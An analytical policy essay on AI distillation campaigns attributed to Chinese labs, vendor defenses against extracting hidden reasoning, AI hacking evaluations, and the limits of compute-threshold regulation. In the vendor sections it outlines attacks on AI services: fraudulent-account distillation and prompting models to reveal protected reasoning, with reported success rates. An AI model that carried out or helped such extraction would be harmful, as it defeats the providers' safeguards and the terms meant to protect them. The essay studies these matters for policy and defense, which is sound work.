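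| LameHug, 2025 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, Alibaba | Hugging Face's service | None reported |
| CopyCop, 2025 | Probably Llama 3 8B, Meta | Operators' own servers | Uncensored versions, Ollama |
| Zhuhai hacker, 2026 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's service | Hermes Agent |
| TeamT5's three groups, 2026 | DeepSeek, probably in all three | Not disclosed | None reported |

WormGPT is the oldest case and the only one in which a small developer supplied the model. Since then, small developers have mostly supplied software that makes other people's models easier to use. Ollama builds on llama.cpp, a free program that the independent developer Georgi Gerganov started in 2023 to run quantized models on ordinary computers. This is an example of compute-saving work from outside the big companies reaching a hostile state.

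Quantization probably didn't make much difference to CopyCop. Even without it, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes, which fits on a single good gaming graphics card, and the GRU was reportedly helping to pay for the servers. Someone renting out a dozen models to petty criminals might gain more from the lower memory use.

None of these reports describes an attacker using a low-compute training recipe such as s1's to teach a model a new skill. ChatBIT comes closest, but its makers haven't shown what the training achieved. An attacker who trained a model this way at home would be among the hardest to discover.

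## What frontier vendors can see, and what they are asked to watch

When a model runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor can log every request, every answer and the account behind them. These logs are the main evidence that Chinese developers have trained models on the outputs of Claude, GPT and Gemini. Vendors publish only summaries of the logs, so outsiders cannot check most of that evidence.

### Millions of questions for Claude

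According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, although Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. MiniMax made over 13 million of them, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. Most of the requests concerned coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, and those grades could guide reinforcement learning. It also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would pass Chinese censorship.

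The average account made about 670 exchanges, which one busy programmer could match. Anthropic says a single request can look harmless, and the pattern becomes clear only when thousands of near-copies arrive from many accounts. It says it is highly confident in its attribution, and that technical data connected the requests to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff.

A vendor can tell from its logs who sent a request more easily than why. Anthropic's best evidence of why concerns MiniMax, which moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release, while MiniMax's own model was still in training. But programmers also switch to new models quickly, and American security agencies later said that MiniMax used Claude Code for its internal software development. So some of the 13 million exchanges may have been ordinary programming, which would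 break Anthropic's rules but would not be distillation.

The output DeepSeek got from Claude could teach a model a narrow skill, but it seems too small to explain much of DeepSeek's general progress. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax works out to about 10,000 tokens per exchange. At that rate, DeepSeek would have got about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, less than half of what it generated with R1 to train its small student models.

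Later accusations involved far more traffic. In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5, 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, according to a news item on the site of the stock exchange operator Euronext. The exchanges went through almost 25,000 accounts, which averaged only about 26 a day each. In September, the radio station WDEZ reported that Anthropic now counted more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts. If all those accounts were active at the peak, each averaged up to about 850 exchanges a day, or one every 100 seconds, which is much easier to notice than 26 a day.

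Anthropic also accused Moonshot and DeepSeek of sending their customers' live conversations to Claude and training on the replies. Some of these conversations contained sensitive information, so a Kimi user's private text may have reached an American company the user had never dealt with.

### OpenAI's case against Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, 2026, concerns hidden reasoning, the text a model writes to work through a problem before it answers. OpenAI shows customers only a summary of this text. The company says the campaign's operators got models to reveal protected reasoning without breaking OpenAI's encryption or gaining direct access to stored conversations.

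*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw the activity on July 1 and counted 16,000 suspicious requests from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by July 28, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. The 16,000 requests were attempts, so their number doesn't show how much reasoning the operators obtained.

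OpenAI linked a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but wasn't sure that all of it was related. As Johnson points out, OpenAI cited no technical evidence for the link and declined to share more "for security reasons". That reason is fair, since details could help the next campaign, but the claim remains unverified. The campaign's busiest days came too late to help Moonshot train Kimi K3, which was already out by July 23.

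### The joint advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI made the broadest accusation so far in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* adds that Beijing tacitly encourages the practice but doesn't direct it.

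The published numbers don't establish the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so a few billion tokens from distillation would be a small addition, although a small set of good examples can matter a lot late in training. Epoch AI guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but Moonshot has also saved compute with the Muon optimizer and its own attention design.

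The list of models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled to train R1 and V3 is also puzzling, because many of the models on it came out after the original V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025). DeepSeek kept updating both, so the table matches each listed model with the first V3 or R1 version released at least four weeks after it.

| Alleged source | Released | First DeepSeek version at least four weeks later |
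|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023, 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
| Gemini 2.5 previews | Spring 2025 | R1-0528, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 | August 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, September 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

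Later versions could therefore account for every model in the table. But the advisory's own dates still don't fit, because the agencies put the distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Sonnet 4.5 existed. The list also can't support the complaint that DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million leaves out the cost of distilled data. That figure comes from the original V3 report, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o on the list clearly predate V3.

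The Moonshot list has problems too. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download. It also counts Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana as two models, although the second is a nickname for the first. Such careless lists make the advisory a poor basis for working out which model learned what from which. They don't make the central accusation false, and the agencies may have good intelligence that they can't publish.

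### Replies from China

China's government rejected the advisory the next day. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) quotes the foreign ministry asking the US to avoid "unfounded accusations or smears". The ministry's spokesperson, Mao Ning, also said she had not read the reports (Global Times, *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China*, 2026), so she was not rebutting the details.

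The commerce ministry gave a fuller argument. It said that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack is a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). It also threatened countermeasures if the US acts against Chinese companies. The agencies already accept that distillation is legitimate in general. They object to fraudulent access and broken terms of use, which the ministry didn't address in this reply.

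TechInformed reported in February that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded to Anthropic's accusations, and Alibaba gave no immediate comment in June. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers saw no evidence for the distillation claim about Kimi K3 and that some pointed to the model's technical innovations. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, because Moonshot could have designed better attention layers and still trained on Claude's answers.

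A lawsuit would force someone to show the evidence. Caixin Global (2026), in an AI-generated summary of its reporting, cites a Chinese compliance specialist who thinks American companies chose lobbying over suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

### Detection, altered answers and shared warnings

The advisory asks vendors to do three things. The first is to detect unusual use, such as an account that uses far more than its subscription would suggest or runs at its maximum from the day it opens. Vendors already do some of this. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) said their general efforts against misuse had "mixed success" and that stricter controls make products harder to use.

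The filters also block some legitimate requests. Anthropic said in October 2026 that its filters against the extraction of reasoning wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of them. Suppose a vendor receives a billion legitimate requests a day (an invented figure) and 3 million from distillers, and its filter catches 90% of the distillers' requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would block 2.7 million requests from distillers and a million legitimate ones. Against a campaign of only 10,000 requests a day, it would block 9,000 and the same million, so less than 1% of the blocked requests would come from distillers. This is why vendors look for groups of related accounts as well as suspicious requests.

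The agencies also want vendors to slightly change their answers to suspected distillers to make them less useful as training data. This is the most troubling of the three requests because a customer who gets a deliberately worse answer may never find out, while one who is blocked by mistake sees an error and can complain. A university group that sends thousands of similar questions to measure a model's medical accuracy could look much like a distiller, and altered answers would corrupt its results. Anthropic says it is developing countermeasures that won't degrade the service for legitimate customers, but that depends on being able to distinguish them from distillers.

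The third request is that model vendors, cloud companies and resellers share findings with each other, since a campaign spread over several services may look small to each company. Built In's *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to share information on distillation. OpenAI told the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, about the July campaign because other companies' models had the same weakness.

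Competition law could limit how far vendors cooperate. Warning a rival about a technical flaw or a fraudulent account should cause little legal trouble. An agreement among rivals to cut off the same customers is riskier, because American antitrust law can treat it as an illegal boycott. OpenAI has advised other developers to align their standards for penalizing accounts with those of their partners. Following that advice could come closer to an illegal boycott if the penalized customer is building a competing model.

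### How well hiding the reasoning works

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on November 20, 2026, describes the company's defenses. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for their hidden reasoning and uses separate classifiers to check inputs and outputs. Investigators also look for related accounts and close them together, thousands to tens of thousands a week, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document.

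In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original defenses and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For the question the model was currently answering, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The attacks came from six models that could change their approach as they went but knew only what an outside customer could see. Because both the model and the defenses changed between the two tests, the figures don't show how much each contributed to the drop.

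A rate of 0.2% is low, but a distiller may not need many successes. Stanford's s1 needed only 1,000 examples of reasoning, which would take about 1,850 attempts to collect at the old rate and 500,000 at the new one. Operators linked to Alibaba reportedly made several times that many exchanges in a day, so a large campaign might still succeed. The defense would mainly help by making distillers send enough requests for OpenAI to notice. A single method could also work much better than the average.

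OpenAI also tested how useful the reasoning is for training another model. It trained two copies of one model on coding and defensive security work by an Astra-class model, giving one copy the full reasoning and the other only the summaries that customers get. After some reinforcement learning, OpenAI gave both copies the largest thinking budget, about 520,000 weighted tokens.

| Test | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
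|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning clearly helped at this budget. But the student that saw only summaries reached about 73% of the full-reasoning student's final score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro, so a student can still get much of the benefit when the reasoning is hidden. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, the summary student did better on ExploitBench, scoring 18.0% against 13.6%. OpenAI says it will continue testing with other students and training methods.

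These defenses burden legitimate customers. If a developer's program edits an earlier part of a conversation, the newer models discard the reasoning that followed and have to think again, which takes more time and money. Anthropic reported that its October defenses cut the reasoning extractable from its platform by a factor of 10 to more than 100, but it also charges for the requests it blocks. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that people running AI agents need to see the reasoning because it often gives the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

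Some people doubt that better defenses can be enough. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls private defenses triage, because distillers replace closed accounts within hours and face almost no penalty. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued in July that technology could solve the problem, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026). But OpenAI's November document also supports sanctions, so the company evidently doesn't expect technology alone to be enough.

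### Testing rivals' open models

Vendors have reasons to watch models that don't run on their servers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI defines a model at this level as one that, with the right tools and access, can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Such a model needs stronger safeguards during development and before release.

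Those safeguards may depend on what other developers do. The framework version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 has a clause on marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguards in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing them wouldn't meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

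To use such a clause responsibly, a vendor has to test rivals' open models properly, which includes retraining them as an attacker would. OpenAI didn't do this for the rival models in its gpt-oss study. This could soon matter, because if open models trail Astra by the four to seven months that AISI measured in July, they will reach its level between January and April 2027.

Vendors would also need to follow published research, since a new training method can make an old open model more dangerous. They could afford the compute to test such methods, since a thousand experiments like the $121 one on Linux privilege escalation would cost only $121,000. Choosing which of many thousands of papers to test, and building a realistic test for each, would take more effort.

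The marginal-risk clause also gives vendors an incentive to find that open models are dangerous, because such a finding may allow them to loosen their own safeguards. Vendors therefore shouldn't be the only judges of that danger. Public institutes such as AISI and CAISI can run the same tests and have no product to sell. Distillation makes the incentive worse, because a vendor whose model was used to train a rival's could then cite the rival's model as a reason to loosen its own safeguards.

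### Early access for defenders

A vendor usually knows what its new model can do before anyone else has access to it. The vendor can let defenders use the model first, so they can find and fix flaws before a comparable open model appears. Anthropic has extended Project Glasswing, its early-access program for defenders, to about 150 new organizations in more than fifteen countries. OpenAI's *Security* page lists a program called Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, announced two days after *Path to Astra*.

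Whether a head start is long enough depends on how quickly people can repair their software:

spare time = early access + lag of open models − time to find, fix and install.

Suppose defenders get the model a month before its release, open models catch up four months after it, and finding and fixing a flaw takes two months. A browser that updates every week then has almost three months to spare. A router that updates every six months could get the fix three months too late. Early access is therefore most useful to organizations that can already update quickly, and 150 organizations can't include many of the small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software. A program that helps them install fixes might do more good than one that finds more flaws.

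### Interests, researchers and blind spots

The vendors making these accusations would gain from measures against their rivals. Osmonbekov (2026) connected Anthropic's dispute with Alibaba to doubts about how well Anthropic could defend its lead, a sensitive question before a share sale. Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers' progress depends partly on American models, and that this strengthens the case for export controls, which it already supported. These interests are a good reason to have someone independent examine Anthropic's logs, though they don't show that the logs are wrong.

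Companies that defend distillation have commercial interests too. According to Caixin Global, Nvidia's chief executive published a letter in July, which Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face also signed, asking policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with unauthorized extraction. Nvidia sells chips to people who train and run open models, and Hugging Face hosts those models. In August, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and publicly described its use of distillation.

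American vendors are also in an awkward position to defend other people's rights over training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright suit over roughly 500,000 books (Fortune, 2026). The settlement undermines its moral case more than its factual one, since a company can infringe copyright and still be right about who used its service.

Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sensibly distinguishes authorized from adversarial distillation. But it also says that distillation transfers skills to small models with "minimal performance loss". That isn't true in general, because DeepSeek's smaller student models have weak science scores. Exaggerating what distillation can do makes broad restrictions look more worthwhile than they are.

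Such restrictions are likely to hurt researchers at universities and small companies. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because people setting up fraudulent accounts exploited those routes most. OpenAI's new usage policy, in force since November 20, forbids using its models to write training data, grade answers or select examples for a model meant to replace its own. Berkeley's NovaSky used GPT-4o-mini to tidy the examples for Sky-T1. It is unclear whether a student project like that counts as a replacement for an OpenAI model, and a cautious university lawyer might conclude that it does.

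The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's February memo to lawmakers accused Chinese university labs, as well as companies, of using its models in ways that would help build competitors. A vendor can't easily tell from the requests alone whether a university lab is collecting data for a paper or for a company. Approved research accounts, each with a named person and a stated purpose, would help honest groups, but they would also give the vendor advance knowledge of work that might criticize its products.

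Most of this monitoring targets companies that send millions of requests. An adversary who wanted only a narrow skill might need 1,000 examples, not many more than the average account collected in Anthropic's February case. The adversary could also use an open model as the teacher. Training and using the student model would then involve no requests to a frontier vendor.

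## What governments can monitor, and where their rules miss small developers

An adversary who downloads an open model and trains it at home never appears in a frontier vendor's logs. A government could still learn what such a person is doing, or will soon be able to do, from other information, but private companies and individuals hold most of it.

| Signal | Who holds it | What it would reveal | Blind spot |
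|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and code | The authors, then everyone | New methods, often months before a developer uses them | Which methods work at scale, and who is copying them |
| Model-sharing sites | Hugging Face and similar hosts | New models, download counts, versions that don't refuse requests | Why someone downloaded a model, and copies shared elsewhere |
| Rented compute | Cloud companies | Who is renting many chips, and for how long | Short jobs, and chips the user owns |
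| Capability tests | Vendors, AISI, CAISI, outside researchers | What a finished model can do | What someone later trains it to do |
| Threat intelligence | Security companies, police, spy agencies | Actual hostile use | Careful attackers, and anything that hasn't happened yet |
| Movement of staff | Employers, immigration officials, readers of author lists | Where unwritten knowledge is going | Remote collaboration, and what people tell each other |

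A government could ask a model-sharing site to remove a dangerous model, but NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from a US Commerce Department agency, points out that people who have the weights can pass them on by other means. The French company Mistral released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Takedown requests are more likely to work for very large models, because most users have to run those in commercial data centers, but they would do little about a model that fits on a laptop.

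### Why compute thresholds miss small developers

Some of the best-known AI rules depend on how much compute a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and gives its developer extra duties. In the US, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Four A100 GPUs would take about 630 years to reach the EU's threshold.

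Kembery's Cambridge master's dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), explains why regulators like such thresholds. Few companies can afford a giant training run, so regulators have few to watch. They can know a run's size before anyone has tested the model. Chips are also physical objects that officials can find and count.

These advantages disappear when a dangerous skill takes little compute. Stanford's s1 took about seven H100-hours of fine-tuning, or 10¹⁹ FLOP, a millionth of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. The Qwen model it started from took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also below the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that even DeepSeek's V4-Pro took slightly less than the threshold, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, though the true figure could be above it. Biden's order also covered only models with at least tens of billions of parameters, which excludes the 4-billion-parameter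 model that learned Linux privilege escalation for $121.

European regulators can also reach a model below the threshold through a panel of scientific experts. Kembery writes that unless the panel intervenes, the developer alone decides whether a small model is safe to release.

Kembery groups the trends that weaken compute rules under the acronym SHADOW, which stands for small, hidden and augmented models, decentralized training, and open weights. Two years later, small and open models have spread widely, but decentralized training has yet to produce a model as good as those people can simply download. Kembery also cites a projection that the cost of training a model of a given ability falls a thousandfold in five years, or about fourfold a year. That is slower than the sixfold a year that Ho and colleagues estimate for algorithms alone.

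### Lowering the line

A regulator could respond by lowering the threshold. To see whether that would work, Puri compared the simulated fraud and propaganda campaigns with five ordinary business and research jobs. The last row below is calculated from the simulation's inputs, at two operations per parameter for each token, and isn't Puri's.

| Job | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Transcribe a day of calls at a 20-seat call center | 10–100 |
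| Screen a day's email for phishing at a firm of 1,000 people | 100–1,000 |
| Recognize objects during four hours of driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Predict the structures of 559 proteins with AlphaFold | 100,000–1 million |
| Train a recommendation engine once | 1–10 million |
| Write the posts for a Brexit-style bot campaign | 10,000–600,000 |

Puri concludes that every ordinary job takes more compute than any of the harmful campaigns, so a rule strict enough to stop the campaigns would disrupt a lot of legitimate work. But by Puri's figures, the bot campaign takes far more compute than the call center or the email filter. Puri also undercounts the email filter's tokens at 800,000, when 1,000 employees with 100 emails of 100 tokens each makes 10 million. Correcting this raises the filter's compute to about 10,000 trillion operations, about the same as the smallest bot campaign.

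Harmful and harmless jobs use overlapping amounts of computing power, so no compute threshold can separate them. The EU's threshold would have to fall by a factor of about 17 million to cover even the largest bot campaign, and a university group with four A100s would then exceed it in 20 minutes.

Puri grants that compute limits could keep attacks small where more compute means more harm, as with drone swarms or mass surveillance. But a propagandist may not need to operate on a large scale, since the Brexit bot network posted only about 65,000 tweets.

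### The "LLM Mirage" and a reply

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that American policy rests on a mistaken belief that national security risk grows with the compute used to train a language model. It traces this belief to research showing that models improve predictably with scale, and to a 2020 paper by Ben Buchanan, who argued that chips give the US leverage because a few suppliers make the advanced ones and governments can control their export. Officials were worried about biological weapons and cyberattacks, but they wrote rules about chips and FLOP.

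Gupta and Reddie think the export rules were easy to bargain away because nobody had defined the harm they were meant to prevent, so the government could relax them without showing that the harm had become less likely. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a framework that limited exports of advanced chips and of some models' weights. Within four months, it announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and harm to diplomatic relations. That December, the government approved sales of Nvidia's H200-class chips to selected customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

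Two military examples show that dangerous AI can be small enough for compute rules to miss. Ukraine's forces use models with only millions of parameters, on small Nvidia boards about a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. A dataset of Chinese origin is used to train models to find the radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither involves a large language model, though, so they are weak evidence about who gains from language-model research.

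Gupta and Reddie would judge systems by tests of what they can do instead of by compute. They would count a system as weaponized if someone intentionally uses it to cause harm or gain a decisive advantage in conflict, or if it could be used that way immediately or after "trivial modification". CAISI would design the tests, and the National AI Research Resource, a public computing program, would provide a secure place to run them. If a cluster of mid-range chips proved to be enough for a dangerous task, the Commerce Department would have to update its thresholds.

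Such tests could catch small models that compute-based rules miss, but they could also be hard on small developers. Gupta and Reddie want anyone who deploys or exports advanced capabilities in data, algorithms or compute to show that these don't materially increase risk. A university that posts a better training algorithm can't test every model that other people might train with it. "Trivial modification" is also hard to define. If $121 of fine-tuning is trivial, many harmless models would count as weapons. Gupta and Reddie say they want to leave room for legitimate research, and they would let independent researchers help shape the tests, but developers who can't prove their work is safe would still have to do so.

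Pilz and colleagues give the best reason to keep concentrating on the largest developers. Dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models that use the most compute, so a government that tests those models can learn about the capabilities before they spread. Pilz and colleagues want large developers to evaluate the risks of wider access and share their findings, and they want governments to use the time before access widens to prepare. If a capability strongly favors attackers, governments should be ready to restrict its spread.

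Events in 2026 fit this argument fairly well. Anyone who tested Claude Mythos 5 at its release had about five months to prepare for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the comparable open model. The argument is weaker for narrow skills that a small team can train into an existing model, because a frontier vendor may never have measured them. Pilz and colleagues claim only that watching large developers addresses the worst risks "at least for a time".

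### Watching open models before restricting them

Biden's 2023 order also asked for a report on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. After receiving 332 public comments, NTIA concluded in July 2024 that the evidence neither justified restrictions nor ruled them out for the future. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, partly by tracking the lag between closed models and open ones. NTIA acknowledged that a government that waits might get proof of a danger only after someone had released the dangerous model, whose weights nobody could then recall.

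President Trump rescinded the order behind the report, as the *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) notes. But CAISI now measures the lag, as NTIA recommended. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI's method treats models like students taking an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and the chance of a correct answer is

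p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

CAISI fitted this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which every 200 extra points triple a model's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times V4-Pro's.

DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro level with models that were only two months old. CAISI's figure is more believable because CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private. V4-Pro was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, which is public, and 34 points behind on PortBench, a private programming test. AISI found shorter lags of four and five months for GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, but only on narrow hacking tasks.

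The institutes' most timely test was of Moonshot's Kimi K3, which went online on July 16, 2026, with its weights planned for publication by July 27. On July 23, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of K3's hacking ability and found that its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks. In AISI's simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, K3 never ran code of its choice, the most serious outcome, while the best models did so on about 20.

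So defenders had up to four days' notice that a free model could sometimes take over a small, poorly defended network, though neither institute could have prevented the release. The assessment was preliminary, because Moonshot's hosting of K3 limited the tests the institutes could run, and K3's overall score came from a single benchmark.

These tests cover finished models from mid-sized developers. CAISI earlier tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, and found it only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Such tests give little warning of a new training method, because the first model to use it may be months away.

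### A voluntary framework, a memorandum and a warning

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026 covers models based on their hacking ability, not on compute. According to its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of that ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order specifically doesn't authorize mandatory licensing.

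The threshold is secret and depends only on a model's ability, so a small model could qualify. But a university can't tell whether its model qualifies without asking the government, and a group that publishes only a training method has no model to submit. Moonshot and DeepSeek have no obvious reason to take part. The order's planned clearinghouse, which would coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, may do more against small adversaries because fixing flaws helps defenders regardless of which model the attacker uses.

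In a White House memorandum of April 23, 2026, the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of using distillation to copy American models on an industrial scale, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies exploiting AI models* (2026). The memorandum promises to share intelligence with American developers, help them improve their defenses and explore ways to hold distillers accountable, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Three American security agencies named specific companies in September. A related House bill would give the government 180 days to identify the distillers, create a public list of them and authorize sanctions.

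The Just Security article favors sanctions but concedes that public evidence doesn't show how much any particular Chinese lab depends on distillation. It also cites an analysis that found a second stage of diffusion, in which Chinese labs pick up each other's abilities from published techniques and open weights. Sanctions on named companies can't easily limit this spread, and they would do even less to limit the spread of an idea that begins in an American university's paper.

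On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cybersecurity agencies of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI would transform hacking within months rather than years. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) advises organizations to connect fewer systems to the internet, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software, limit access to critical systems and rehearse for a breach.

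Uren takes this as an admission that governments can no longer keep powerful hacking tools away from criminals, and calls the attempt "an unwinnable battle". The agencies didn't go that far, and their statement doesn't mention open-weight models or small developers. Still, the advice is sound whether the attacker uses Claude, Kimi or a student's fine-tuned Qwen.

Nearly all of this monitoring concerns things that companies have already built. Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024), in *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, want governments to also study what enemies could build. A hostile state might use models or methods very different from those of private companies, so safety tests of commercial products wouldn't reveal them. Zelikow and colleagues compare this work to vaccine research, where scientists handle dangerous pathogens in secure laboratories, and expect some of it to need classified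 data and help from frontier companies.

They have powerful states in mind, but the same idea would work for studying small adversaries and would cost much less. A government could give a few engineers an open model, the published literature and $10,000 of rented compute, and see what they can make in a month. OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss was a version of this with more resources. Criminals would want the engineers' methods, so the government would need to protect the results while still telling defenders enough to be useful.

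### Universities

American export law does not restrict most university research. Under the Export Administration Regulations, researchers generally need no license to share fundamental research results that they intend to publish, and software that is already public is mostly exempt too. NSDD-189, a directive President Reagan issued in 1985, set the underlying policy that the government should classify federally funded basic research if it needs protection and otherwise leave it unrestricted. A university group can therefore post a paper and its code where anyone can use them, including Moonshot and the Russian intelligence services.

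The exemption depends on the freedom to publish. A laboratory that lets a sponsor withhold its results can lose the exemption, and showing controlled technology to a foreign student may then count as an export to the student's home country. A rule that required researchers to get approval for papers on efficient training could therefore affect who can work in the laboratory as well as what it publishes.

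Research-security rules mainly cover people and money. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 directed funding agencies to require security programs at institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research support. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars participants in "malign" foreign talent programs from federal research awards. These rules might expose a professor with a secret salary from a Chinese laboratory. They don't require anyone to consider whether a paper would help an adversary, and they wouldn't have stopped Muon, whose lead author was an independent researcher.

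The government also pays for open models. In August 2025, the National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced $152 million for the Allen Institute for AI to build open models for science. This funding gives the government some influence over the institute that it doesn't have over Moonshot. It could, for example, pay for a capability test before each release and ask for a few weeks' notice of the results. But claiming a right to block publication would probably end the research's exemption from export rules.

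Stricter limits would hinder scientific research. Most of the papers that Miller and colleagues found to depend on open weights had university authors. NTIA says that open models bring people with fewer resources into AI research and let hospitals and banks use AI without sending their data to a vendor. Publication also lets others find mistakes, as Gudibande and colleagues did with imitation models like Alpaca.

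Limits on publishing would also hurt defenders, who use open models. Epoch AI needed one for the Firefox experiment that led Mozilla to fix a previously unknown flaw, and Hugging Face used one during a breach. If American universities stopped publishing, Chinese companies would still release weights, and American defenders would depend on those models even more.

A much less burdensome option is for researchers to hold back the most hazardous part of a project, as a New York University team did with PromptLock. That approach suits a working attack tool better than a general method for cheaper training, because the part of a training method that helps adversaries is the same part that helps everyone else.

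### A tenfold saving, posted with code

Tenfold savings do happen. According to Pilz and colleagues, GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Suppose a university group now finds a single method that saves as much, tests it in runs of 10²⁰ FLOP, which take its four A100s a little over two days each, and posts the paper and code. If algorithms normally improve sixfold a year, the method is worth

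ln(10) / ln(6) ≈ 1.3 years of progress.

The dates below are guesses based on the cases of Muon and Kimi K3.

| Time after posting | Who would notice | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before | The authors, perhaps a colleague or funder | Wait, leave out the code, or tell CAISI |
| First week | Researchers in the same field, some at rival companies | Repeat the small test |
| First month or two | Frontier vendors and mid-sized developers | Test it at a larger scale, usually in private |
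| About six months | AISI, CAISI and anyone who downloads the first open model trained with it | Measure its abilities and warn defenders |
| Later | People investigating attacks | Fix the flaws and look for the attackers |

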